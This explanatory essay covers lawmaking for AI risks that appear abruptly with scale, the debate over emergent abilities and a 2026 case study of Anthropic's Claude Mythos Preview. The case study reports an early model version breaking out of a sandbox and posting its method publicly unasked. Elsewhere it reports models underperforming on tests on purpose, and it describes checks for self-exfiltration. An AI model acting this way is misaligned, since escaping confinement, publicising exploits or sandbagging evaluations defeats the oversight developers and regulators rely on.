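# Writing law for risks that appear abruptly with scale

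## What it means for a risk to appear abruptly, and why law finds it hard

An abrupt risk is absent or negligible while an activity stays below some scale, and becomes serious soon above it. The scale may be the tonnage of a chemical, the dose of a drug, the mass of a metal or the amount of computation that goes into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers have trouble with such risks because most safety law grew out of accidents. People got hurt, investigators worked out why, and a legislature or an agency wrote a rule. With an abrupt risk, there may be no small accidents to investigate before the large one.

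Environmental law usually controls harm only after it has occurred. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the example of cars: people put millions of dirty ones on the road before they began to clean them up. The article counts this as more or less a success because the controls did catch up, but says this approach depends on nature being able to withstand the damage in the meantime without sudden collapse or irreversible change. That condition may not hold for an abrupt risk.

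Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have disasters so rarely that they also learn from near misses, which the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes as fragments of an accident that occur without the accident itself. Near misses are more common than accidents and cost little to study, and they preceded the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and the explosion at the Morton Salt chemical plant. But a plant that runs below the scale where the danger starts may produce no near misses. Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) similarly distinguishes common problems, which societies can learn to handle through experience, from rare catastrophes, which they misperceive and mismanage.

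The historian of science David Collingridge described the general difficulty as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to control it well, and by the time they know enough, too many of them have an interest in carrying on with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Rules made early may be useless or harmful, and rules that wait for conclusive evidence may come after the damage.

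### Three meanings of "abrupt"

People use "abrupt" for a change that is sharp as scale grows, fast in calendar time, or unpredicted, and they often combine these meanings. The National Research Council's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2002) gives two definitions. In the technical one, the climate crosses a threshold and moves to a new state faster than the cause of the change. In the policy one, the change is so rapid and unexpected that people and ecosystems have difficulty adapting, which combines speed with surprise. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, researchers who debate the "emergent" abilities of language models usually mean abilities that appear suddenly as models grow and are also unpredictable, which combines sharpness with surprise.

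An invented example shows the difference between the three. Suppose a merchant stores a heap of powder that produces heat throughout but loses it only at the surface, so a bigger heap runs hotter. A fire is practically impossible below 38 tonnes, but above 42 tonnes the heap will more likely than not catch fire within the year. Every trade handbook includes these figures, and the merchant adds one tonne a year. The change is sharp in scale, but it takes four years and everyone can foresee it.

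Now suppose a different powder, where each tonne adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a fire. The merchant buys out a rival and goes from 10 tonnes to 400 in a week, which raises the chance from 1% to 40%. There is no quantity at which this powder suddenly becomes more dangerous, and anyone with the handbook could have calculated the increase, but the risk still rose abruptly because the stock grew so quickly.

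A risk can also come as a surprise without rising abruptly. Suppose the heap of the second powder again grows by one tonne a year, but the handbook lists the powder as fireproof. After thirty years the heap burns. The fire is a surprise because nobody had thought to test for the risk, even though it had risen slowly and evenly.

A limit of 35 tonnes deals with the first merchant, and the legislature can take its time writing it. With the merchant who buys out a rival, the problem is timing, because an inspector has to hear of the purchase before it goes through. A tonnage limit doesn't help when the handbook is wrong, because nobody knows that one is needed. Somebody first has to test the powder with a flame.

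A risk is abrupt if it rises sharply with scale. How quickly and unexpectedly it arrives determines how much time people have to deal with it. Risks from AI may be sharp, fast and unexpected at once.

### How developers train, scale and test a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. The model learns facts through this process, such as that apples grow on trees, without anyone entering them. As CSET explains, programmers choose the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the finished model can do.

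Pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward the answers they want. They then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser, and put it to use. Internal deployment means use inside the company that made the model, before or without public release. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public, so a duty that begins only when a product goes on sale may begin late.

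Scaling a model means giving it more parameters, more training text and more computation. As a model scales, its average error in predicting text falls smoothly. Its scores on particular tasks improve less evenly and can appear to jump suddenly, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether these jumps are real.

The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 530,000 chips running without pause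 for a week to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50,000 for between ten and eleven weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these quantities, estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Because training compute is growing quickly, a risk that appears abruptly with scale can also appear abruptly in time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If a danger were absent at one amount of compute and serious at four times that amount, the leading developers would cross that interval in about ten months at this pace. Training methods are also improving. Bengio and colleagues cite projections that developers will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. If the danger depends on what the compute achieves, the ten months shrink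 to between five and seven. A developer whose next model uses ten times the compute of its last would have no model in between to examine, unless it paused to test the larger one partway through training.

Training compute does not capture everything that makes a model more capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers have also made large gains by letting models compute for longer on each question. An old model can therefore become dangerous while its recorded training compute barely changes.

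A capability evaluation tests more directly whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. In a hacking evaluation, testers might give the model software with known flaws and count how many it finds and exploits. Other evaluations are slow. In an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, groups of researchers drew up plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without, and others scored the plans. The experiment took hundreds of hours. CSET notes that a similar trial of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, came almost a year after the model's release.

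A test can also confirm that a model has a capability but cannot rule it out. When a model fails, the testers may not have found the right way to ask, and a technique discovered later may bring the capability out, as telling models to work step by step did. Bengio and colleagues add the newer problem that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and sometimes do worse in tests than they could.

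### The legal tools

Legislators have fairly few tools for dealing with dangerous activities, and these differ in when they apply and who must produce the evidence.

A licence is permission that an authority must grant before an activity is lawful. It is required before any harm occurs, and the activity does not start unless the applicant produces the evidence.

Notification is a duty to tell an authority before or when one does something. If the law adds a waiting period, the notifier must wait a set time and may then go ahead unless the authority has objected. The notifier supplies the facts on the form, but the authority must find grounds for an objection before that time runs out. Without a waiting period, officials still learn of the activity, possibly well before any harm, but it can go on while they read the file.

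Disclosure rules require a firm to publish information such as its test results or safety plan, usually around the time a product goes on sale or after an incident. The firm produces the evidence, and researchers, customers and journalists judge it, but no official needs to approve it.

Liability law applies after harm has occurred. The injured person sues and has to prove the damage and its cause, and in a negligence case also that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The prospect of paying damages may still make a firm careful beforehand.

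A prohibition bars an activity altogether, before any harm occurs. Legislators need enough evidence to justify the ban when they pass it, and after that, anyone who wants to lift it has to justify doing so.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and rules made in advance: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these considerations favor different systems. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors leaving the precautions to them and making them pay for mistakes. But a sudden, very large harm may exceed everything a company owns, and the company would pay nothing for the damage beyond that point. Victims may also struggle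 to trace the harm to a particular design choice when one company built the model, another built the product and a third party used it.

### Triggers, warning time and two kinds of error

Each of these duties needs a trigger, a measurable fact that makes it apply, such as a tonnage, an amount of compute or a test result. Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a first filter for AI because it is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as data centre owners can check it. They concede that compute is a crude guide to danger and that a capability evaluation comes closer, but an evaluation can only be done once there is a model to test. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a compute threshold as a reason to examine a model more closely, not as a precise measure of the harm it could do.

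Warning time runs from the first sign of danger that a regulator could detect to the first serious harm. It depends on both the danger and what the regulator measures. The merchant's heap grows warm before it burns, so an inspector with a thermometer has more time than one who watches for smoke. Within the warning time, somebody has to notice the sign, decide what it means, issue an order and make sure it is obeyed. A new statute will rarely pass in that time. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation usually takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. An agency that already has the power to act could be much quicker.

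The choice of trigger also affects how much notice an authority gets. A duty tied to planned compute can apply before training begins, and training itself may take months. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A duty tied to a test result applies only once someone has run the test, and by then employees may already be using the model. However, a large compute figure is only weak evidence that anything is wrong, so an authority may get months of notice without knowing how to respond.

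A trigger can catch harmless activity, which costs money, delays useful work and takes up officials' attention, or it can miss harmful activity. The National Academy of Engineering found the same trade-off in systems for reporting near misses. If the threshold for reporting is too low, false alarms overwhelm the system and people stop valuing it, while a threshold that is too high leaves serious events unreported, especially ones nobody had anticipated. The Academy adds that it may be impossible to define precisely what to report in new technologies.

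With an abrupt risk, the exact position of the trigger matters more. In the powder example, the legislature might set the limit at 45 tonnes when it should have been 35. If the risk rises evenly, the heaps wrongly allowed have a 3.5 to 4.5% chance of fire each year, hardly different from heaps just under the proper limit. If the risk is abrupt, the heaps between 42 and 45 tonnes will probably burn. A limit of 20 tonnes is too low. It still prevents some fires if the risk rises evenly, but if the risk is abrupt, restricting heaps between 20 and 38 tonnes adds practically no safety. A legislature that knows where the risk jumps can avoid nearly all errors of both kinds, while one that has to guess can err badly in either direction. Which error is worse depends on the consequences of each and on how much the legislature would learn by waiting.

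The right compute threshold may also change over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it: experience may show that models just above it are fairly safe, and as compute gets cheaper, more small developers will cross a threshold that legislators meant for a few large companies.

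## Do abilities of language models appear suddenly? The dispute since 2022

Nobody knows how much compute it will take for a dangerous ability to appear in a language model, and researchers disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly at all. Some report that models fail at a task up to a certain size and then succeed. Others reply that the models improve steadily but the tests don't detect the improvement until late. Steady improvement could give regulators more warning, provided that someone measures it.

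### The curves of 2022

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tests that large models passed and smaller ones failed. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that nobody can predict such an ability by extending the curve of the smaller models' scores.

Most of Wei and colleagues' data came from five model families, each containing similar models of different sizes: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In the typical test, researchers showed a model a few solved examples and then a new question, without training it any further. Wei and colleagues plotted the scores against training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed at the level of random guessing and then rose well above it as compute increased.

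On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to the one with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. LaMDA models began to succeed only at 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that include history and law, models at about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and models at 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Wei and colleagues list where each ability first appeared, and a few of their entries show how far apart these points lie:

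| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training on written-out working | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving mathematical word problems step by step | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
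| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 had failed the test in the last entry even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and proposed building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had much the same design as GPT-3 but was far larger, and it passed. GPT-3's failure had therefore been poor evidence about how a larger model would perform.

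These figures are out of date, since Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 200 times the largest number in the table. The table also shows a problem with writing such a number into law, which is that the compute needed for an ability can fall. Training on written-out working began to help models add eight-digit numbers at less than a two-hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 needed to add three-digit numbers without it. Wei and colleagues give other examples. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, trained with more compute, had not, perhaps because Google had trained PaLM on better text. Researchers at first needed models with 68 billion parameters to get them to follow written instructions for new tasks, but others soon managed it with 11 billion.

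The curves also have few points. PaLM's success at comparing word meanings appeared between a model trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and one trained with roughly ten times as much. The score may have jumped somewhere in that gap or risen gradually across it.

Wei and colleagues pointed out another possible weakness themselves. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model may improve for a long time while its score stays at zero. On the six tasks they checked, small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They did not think this explained everything, since flat curves also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also warned that dangers, such as inadvertent deception and the writing of harmful content, could emerge in the same way as skills.

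### How the scoring can produce a jump

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of whether it gets the others right. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Right tokens out of ten, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
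|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The score for whole answers rises by 35 percentage points between the top row and the second, as the model goes from five right tokens to nine. It rises by another 55 points between the second row and the last, though the model gains less than one more right token. A researcher who looks only at the right-hand column sees a model that could not do the task and then, after a modest improvement, could do it almost every time.

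*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) bases its argument on a calculation that starts from the smooth fall in a model's average prediction error, or loss, as the model grows. As an illustration, it lets the loss per token for a model with N parameters be (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N increases. The probability of a right token is then p = exp(−loss), and the probability that all L tokens of an answer are right is about p^L. In an invented example where every tenfold increase in size halves the loss and p starts at 0.5, the score for ten-token answers goes from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%, although the loss never changes suddenly.

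If researchers instead count the tokens they would have to correct, the expected number is about L × (1 − p), where L is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability that each one is correct. Each improvement in p reduces the count by a proportional amount, so the curve has no sudden jump.

A short test makes the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions, the same score as a model that can't answer any. A tester needs thousands of questions to tell the two apart.

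Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the argument by asking four models of the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for entirely correct answers, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. They then graded the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, and the improvement became smooth. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict grading.

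Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples. They reasoned that if sudden jumps came from the models, the jumps should appear under most reasonable scoring methods. But at most five of the 39 methods used in BIG-Bench produced any. More than 92% of the abilities Wei had listed as emergent appeared under just two methods, one that requires an exact match with the right answer and one that gives a point if the model rates the right option above all others. For LaMDA, whose answers were public, they replaced the all-or-nothing score on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps they examined disappeared.

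Finally, they tried to produce sudden jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only pictures with an error below a cutoff they chose, the networks appeared to gain the ability abruptly. They did the same with networks that recognise handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network got every character in a group right.

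For arithmetic, this evidence is strong because the researchers changed only the grading. The picture experiments prove only that a choice of score can create a jump, not that every jump in language models came about that way. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported abilities were mirages, but they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They could not examine Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM because those models were private.

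The public heard a less guarded message. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, named Schaeffer and colleagues' work one of its outstanding papers of 2023. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported other scientists' objection that the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

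### Jumps that survive a change of score

In a direct reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Two models with the same loss got about the same scores, even if one was small and trained on a lot of text while the other was large and trained on less. The researchers therefore plotted scores against loss rather than size or compute.

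On eight of the 12 sets, the scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a collection of mathematical word problems in each language. On these, models of all sizes did no better than random guessing, which is about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, until the loss reached about 2.2. Their scores then began to improve. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous scores, including the probability that the model gives to the right option, and found that improvement still began at the same loss.

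They also explain why the Brier score had seemed to remove the jumps. Suppose an exam has four options per question, and each option is right equally often. A model that always answers "A" with full certainty gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a 25% probability on every question gets 0.75, half the first model's score, although neither has learned anything about the questions. An improvement is therefore evidence of ability only once the score falls below 0.75. According to Du and colleagues, only the largest LaMDA model beat the corresponding threshold in the tests that Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored.

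However, Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat up to a point and then climb gradually. This is less alarming than a leap from nothing to mastery, but hardly easier to foresee, because the flat scores contain no information about where the rise will begin. A danger can therefore grow at a moderate pace and still surprise a regulator if the only record of it is scores at chance level.

A loss threshold also explains why compute thresholds keep moving, since better methods reach the same loss with less compute. But a loss threshold written into law would be hard to apply across developers. Du and colleagues point out that loss depends on the text a developer trains on and how the developer splits it into tokens. A loss of 2.2 in one company's records may correspond to 2.0 or 2.5 in another's. An authority would have to make every developer measure loss on one common text, and even then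 the comparison would be rough.

### Jumps during training, and luck

The debate so far has been about comparisons between finished models of different sizes. Other researchers have tracked a single model during training and found that some skills appear over a very short stretch of it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes the best-known case, called grokking. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic first memorised the examples and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly got the new ones right.

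Hong and Hong trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one letter at a time. At one point early in training, it went from producing fragments to producing proper words. The usual loss curve did not show the change, but statistics about the words did. This is a single small model, and forming English words is far from anything a legislator would worry about. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a smooth loss curve means nothing abrupt is happening in the model.

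In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues published better evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a set of public models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. Each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, had ten models that started from different random numbers. One task was to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text. The probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply from one saved copy to the next. For most of training, successive copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the training.

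Baherwani and colleagues also identified what had changed inside the model. Language models of this type have attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to predicting the next one. Just when the skill appeared, several heads switched from weighting all earlier tokens about equally to giving most weight to the few that mattered. When the researchers copied these new patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, it could do most of what the later version could.

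Scoring cannot explain this result, since the researchers tracked the probability itself. They found similar jumps in three other tasks. But the models are hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, and the tasks are simple. A skill such as finding software flaws presumably combines many patterns, and if a model learns these at different times, the overall skill could still grow smoothly.

Chance partly determined when a model learned the task. Larger models learned it sooner on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten learned it. Some of the small models learned it, while others that differed only in their starting numbers never did. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) had already studied this role of chance in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, and they argue that it accounts for many of the jumps that Wei and others had plotted.

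In one study, researchers trained small models on addition, using hundreds of random starts for each size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success once more than half of the models succeeded.

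Suppose that 30% of training runs at one size produce a model with a given ability, and 60% do at the next size. A developer normally trains only one model of each size because large runs are expensive. It may well see the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and conclude that the ability requires the larger size, even though 30% of the smaller models would have had it.

The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the difference between models was real. They also found a threshold: models with fewer than three layers failed from every random start, but with three layers some starts succeeded. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. Someone who trained many models of each size would therefore have seen the first rare successes early, but doing this at frontier scale would be prohibitively expensive.

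To get closer to real language models, they took two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, erased the final layers, and retrained each model from 80 random starts on mixtures of news and exam questions. With one mixture, the 80 versions of the smaller model split into a group that learned to give answers in the required form and a group that never did, while all 80 versions of the larger model learned it. The researchers acknowledge that this method is a shortcut in place of training from scratch. The skill tested is mostly answering with a letter from A to D.

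If the finding holds for frontier models, a regulator could conclude less from a failed test. The result would apply only to the model tested, and another company could train one that passes with the same amount of compute.

### Can smaller models give a warning?

Regulators could cope with sudden abilities if someone could predict them. For tasks at which existing models have some success, forecasts have held across large increases in compute. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase in compute takes more than four years. Forecasting is harder for tasks at which every existing model fails.

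Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial solution. They took models that had been guessing at random on a task and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of that task. Some of the models began to succeed, so the bend in the curve moved towards weaker models, and it moved further when they used more examples. They fitted a curve to show how this shift varied with the number of examples, then extended it back to the handful of examples that an ordinary question contains to forecast where the bend would lie without fine-tuning.

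The researchers checked the method on four standard tests, using models whose later results they already knew. From versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, none of which did meaningfully better than chance, they predicted where models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would begin to succeed. The forecasts were accurate on all four tests. They then left out the more advanced versions to see how early they could make a forecast. For MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, they could do so using versions trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. For the other two tests, which covered common sense and grammar, they needed versions trained with about half.

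Since frontier compute doubles every 5.2 months, these factors amount to a lead of five to eleven months. Better algorithms and the time needed for fine-tuning both shorten that lead. A tenfold increase in compute from one model to the next would exceed the whole range of these factors.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They forecast that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because there is no larger LLaMA 2 model.

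The method would be awkward to apply to dangerous abilities. To forecast when models will be able to plan a biological attack, a laboratory would need worked examples of such plans and would have to train a model on them. This would usefully show what a malicious user could get out of today's model with the same effort, but it would also make the laboratory's model more dangerous.

In 2024, some of the researchers who had blamed the scoring in 2023 studied why abilities are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation, for five families of models and 12 tests. The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the right answer among everything it could write. In the test they use as their main example,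 this probability tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. The next step counts only the listed options and takes the right answer's share of the probability given to them. That share tracked compute closely for only about 40% of the questions. Marking each answer as right or wrong reduced the percentage further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.6. Forecasting the score would therefore require forecasting the probability of every wrong option for every question, and those probabilities fluctuate as models grow. The errors do not cancel out over many questions. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had smoothed the curves in 2023, did not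 help, so a continuous score can make a curve look gentler without making it much easier to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often forecasts of this sort would work in practice. In 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study (39%), scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. Sudden jumps account for some of the other 28, but forecasts would also fail on tasks where scores got worse as the models improved at predicting text, rose and fell, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

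Even an orderly curve may reflect how the test was set up rather than the task itself. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups that had tested models on the same common-sense questions but with different set-ups, including different numbers of answer options. One group's scores went up and down, while the other's followed a clean curve. In another comparison, changing only the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training collections came out better. The researchers allow that better methods may one day make forecasts from such curves reliable, and their data come from fairly small models. But an authority that received a company's forecast today would have to ask for evidence that the curve holds for that particular test and set-up.

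Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) is part of a more hopeful line of research that looks for quantities easier to extrapolate than test scores. It cites a comparison of 31 models on 12 tests in which scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text, with a correlation of about −0.95 between scores and the bits needed per character. This relationship could help predict how capable a model will be in general, but it is less useful for predicting a specific skill that no model yet has, because there are no scores to correlate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting phenomena in scaling, then gives the objection that they may be a mirage.

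The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Much of the sudden improvement that Wei and colleagues saw in arithmetic came from strict grading and short tests. Some skills do begin at a threshold, at least in small models, however they are scored. Nobody has published curves detailed enough to tell which description fits the abilities that worry governments. A cautious legislator would assume that forecasts from smaller models will sometimes succeed and will give months of notice when they do.

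### When the harm is all-or-nothing

Strict grading may be a poor way to study how models learn, but it is often the right way to describe a danger. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, doesn't let an attacker in if it is only nine-tenths correct. Snell and colleagues reply to the mirage argument that the measure that matters for policy may itself be discontinuous. If so, the harm arrives suddenly even though the model has been improving all along.

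If an attack consists of ten steps that must all succeed, the numbers in the earlier table apply. A model that completes each step half the time succeeds in about one attack in a thousand, so it would probably score zero in a test with 200 attempts. Yet an attacker who can try 1,000 times, at little cost and without being noticed, has a 62% chance of getting in at least once. The model would look harmless in the test but already be dangerous to anyone who doesn't watch for repeated attacks. If the model completes each step 90% of the time, the attacker succeeds in about one attempt in three.

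Testers could anticipate the rise in completed attacks if they recorded how many steps each attempt completed before it failed. At a success rate of 0.5 per step, the average attempt completes one step. At 0.75 it completes almost three, and at 0.9 almost six. The share of attempts that complete the whole attack rises from 0.1% to 6% and then to 35%. An official who had the step counts would have reason to ask questions at 0.75, or to require more tests before the developer trains a larger model.

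The warning could still fail. Testers have to divide the attack into steps in advance, and a model may find a route they did not think of. The steps also differ in difficulty. If models can complete the first four steps but not the fifth, measured partial progress stays as flat as the number of completed attacks. If the fifth step requires a skill that models learn abruptly, they could complete the remaining steps soon after learning it.

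Smooth improvement protects people only if someone measures it while the attacks are still failing. A company might measure it for its own purposes and keep the results private, or it might record only whether the attack worked, which is cheaper and makes for better publicity. If a law requires developers to report whether their model can carry out an attack, they will truthfully answer "no" until shortly before the answer becomes "yes". To reveal the improvement earlier, the law would have to require developers to test smaller or half-trained models, give credit for partial success, and show the results to an authority before the next model is finished.

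## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability in 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was much better at breaking into software than any it had built before. Anthropic said it would not sell the model to the public. The case is useful because Anthropic published a fairly detailed account of what it knew and when, and outsiders tested the model within weeks.

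### From training to restricted release

While Mythos Preview was still in training, early results suggested that it would have very strong general abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, this worried the company enough that it took a new precaution. It delayed wide internal use of an early version for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks on whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. For instance, testers tried to get it to steal its own parameters and checked whether it was doing badly on tests on purpose. They found no evidence of consistent harmful goals, and internal use began on 24 February.

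Anthropic concedes that this review missed the most worrying behaviour, and that staff discovered it only by using the model. In one later test, a researcher's simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Such behaviour was rare and occurred mostly in long working sessions, which testers could hardly reproduce in a day.

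The review dealt with what the model might do on its own initiative. Anthropic's security testers soon had a first answer to a separate question, how much it could help a criminal attack other people's software. They told Bloomberg, in remarks repeated in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, that they knew within hours of getting the model that it was different. Over the next weeks they used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

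On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave organisations access to it for defensive use. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The aim was for them to repair their software before other developers had similar models. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when it was announced.

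Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had rewritten in February, did not require any of this. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the policy. Under the policy, it had examined whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, sabotage the company's work or automate research, and had concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It described the hacking tests separately. A law that only required developers to follow their published safety policies would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from selling the model to everyone on 7 April.

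By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. On 9 June the company released a successor in two forms. Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, went to the existing partners. Fable 5 was open to anyone and is the same model with filters that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

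Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's filters. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says AI companies were then working in an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Anthropic still limits the Mythos models, most recently Mythos 5.2, to organisations it has vetted.

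### How Anthropic measured the jump

In its system card, Anthropic examined whether its models were improving faster than before. This is hard to tell from any single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers move on to a harder one. Anthropic therefore adapted an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing.

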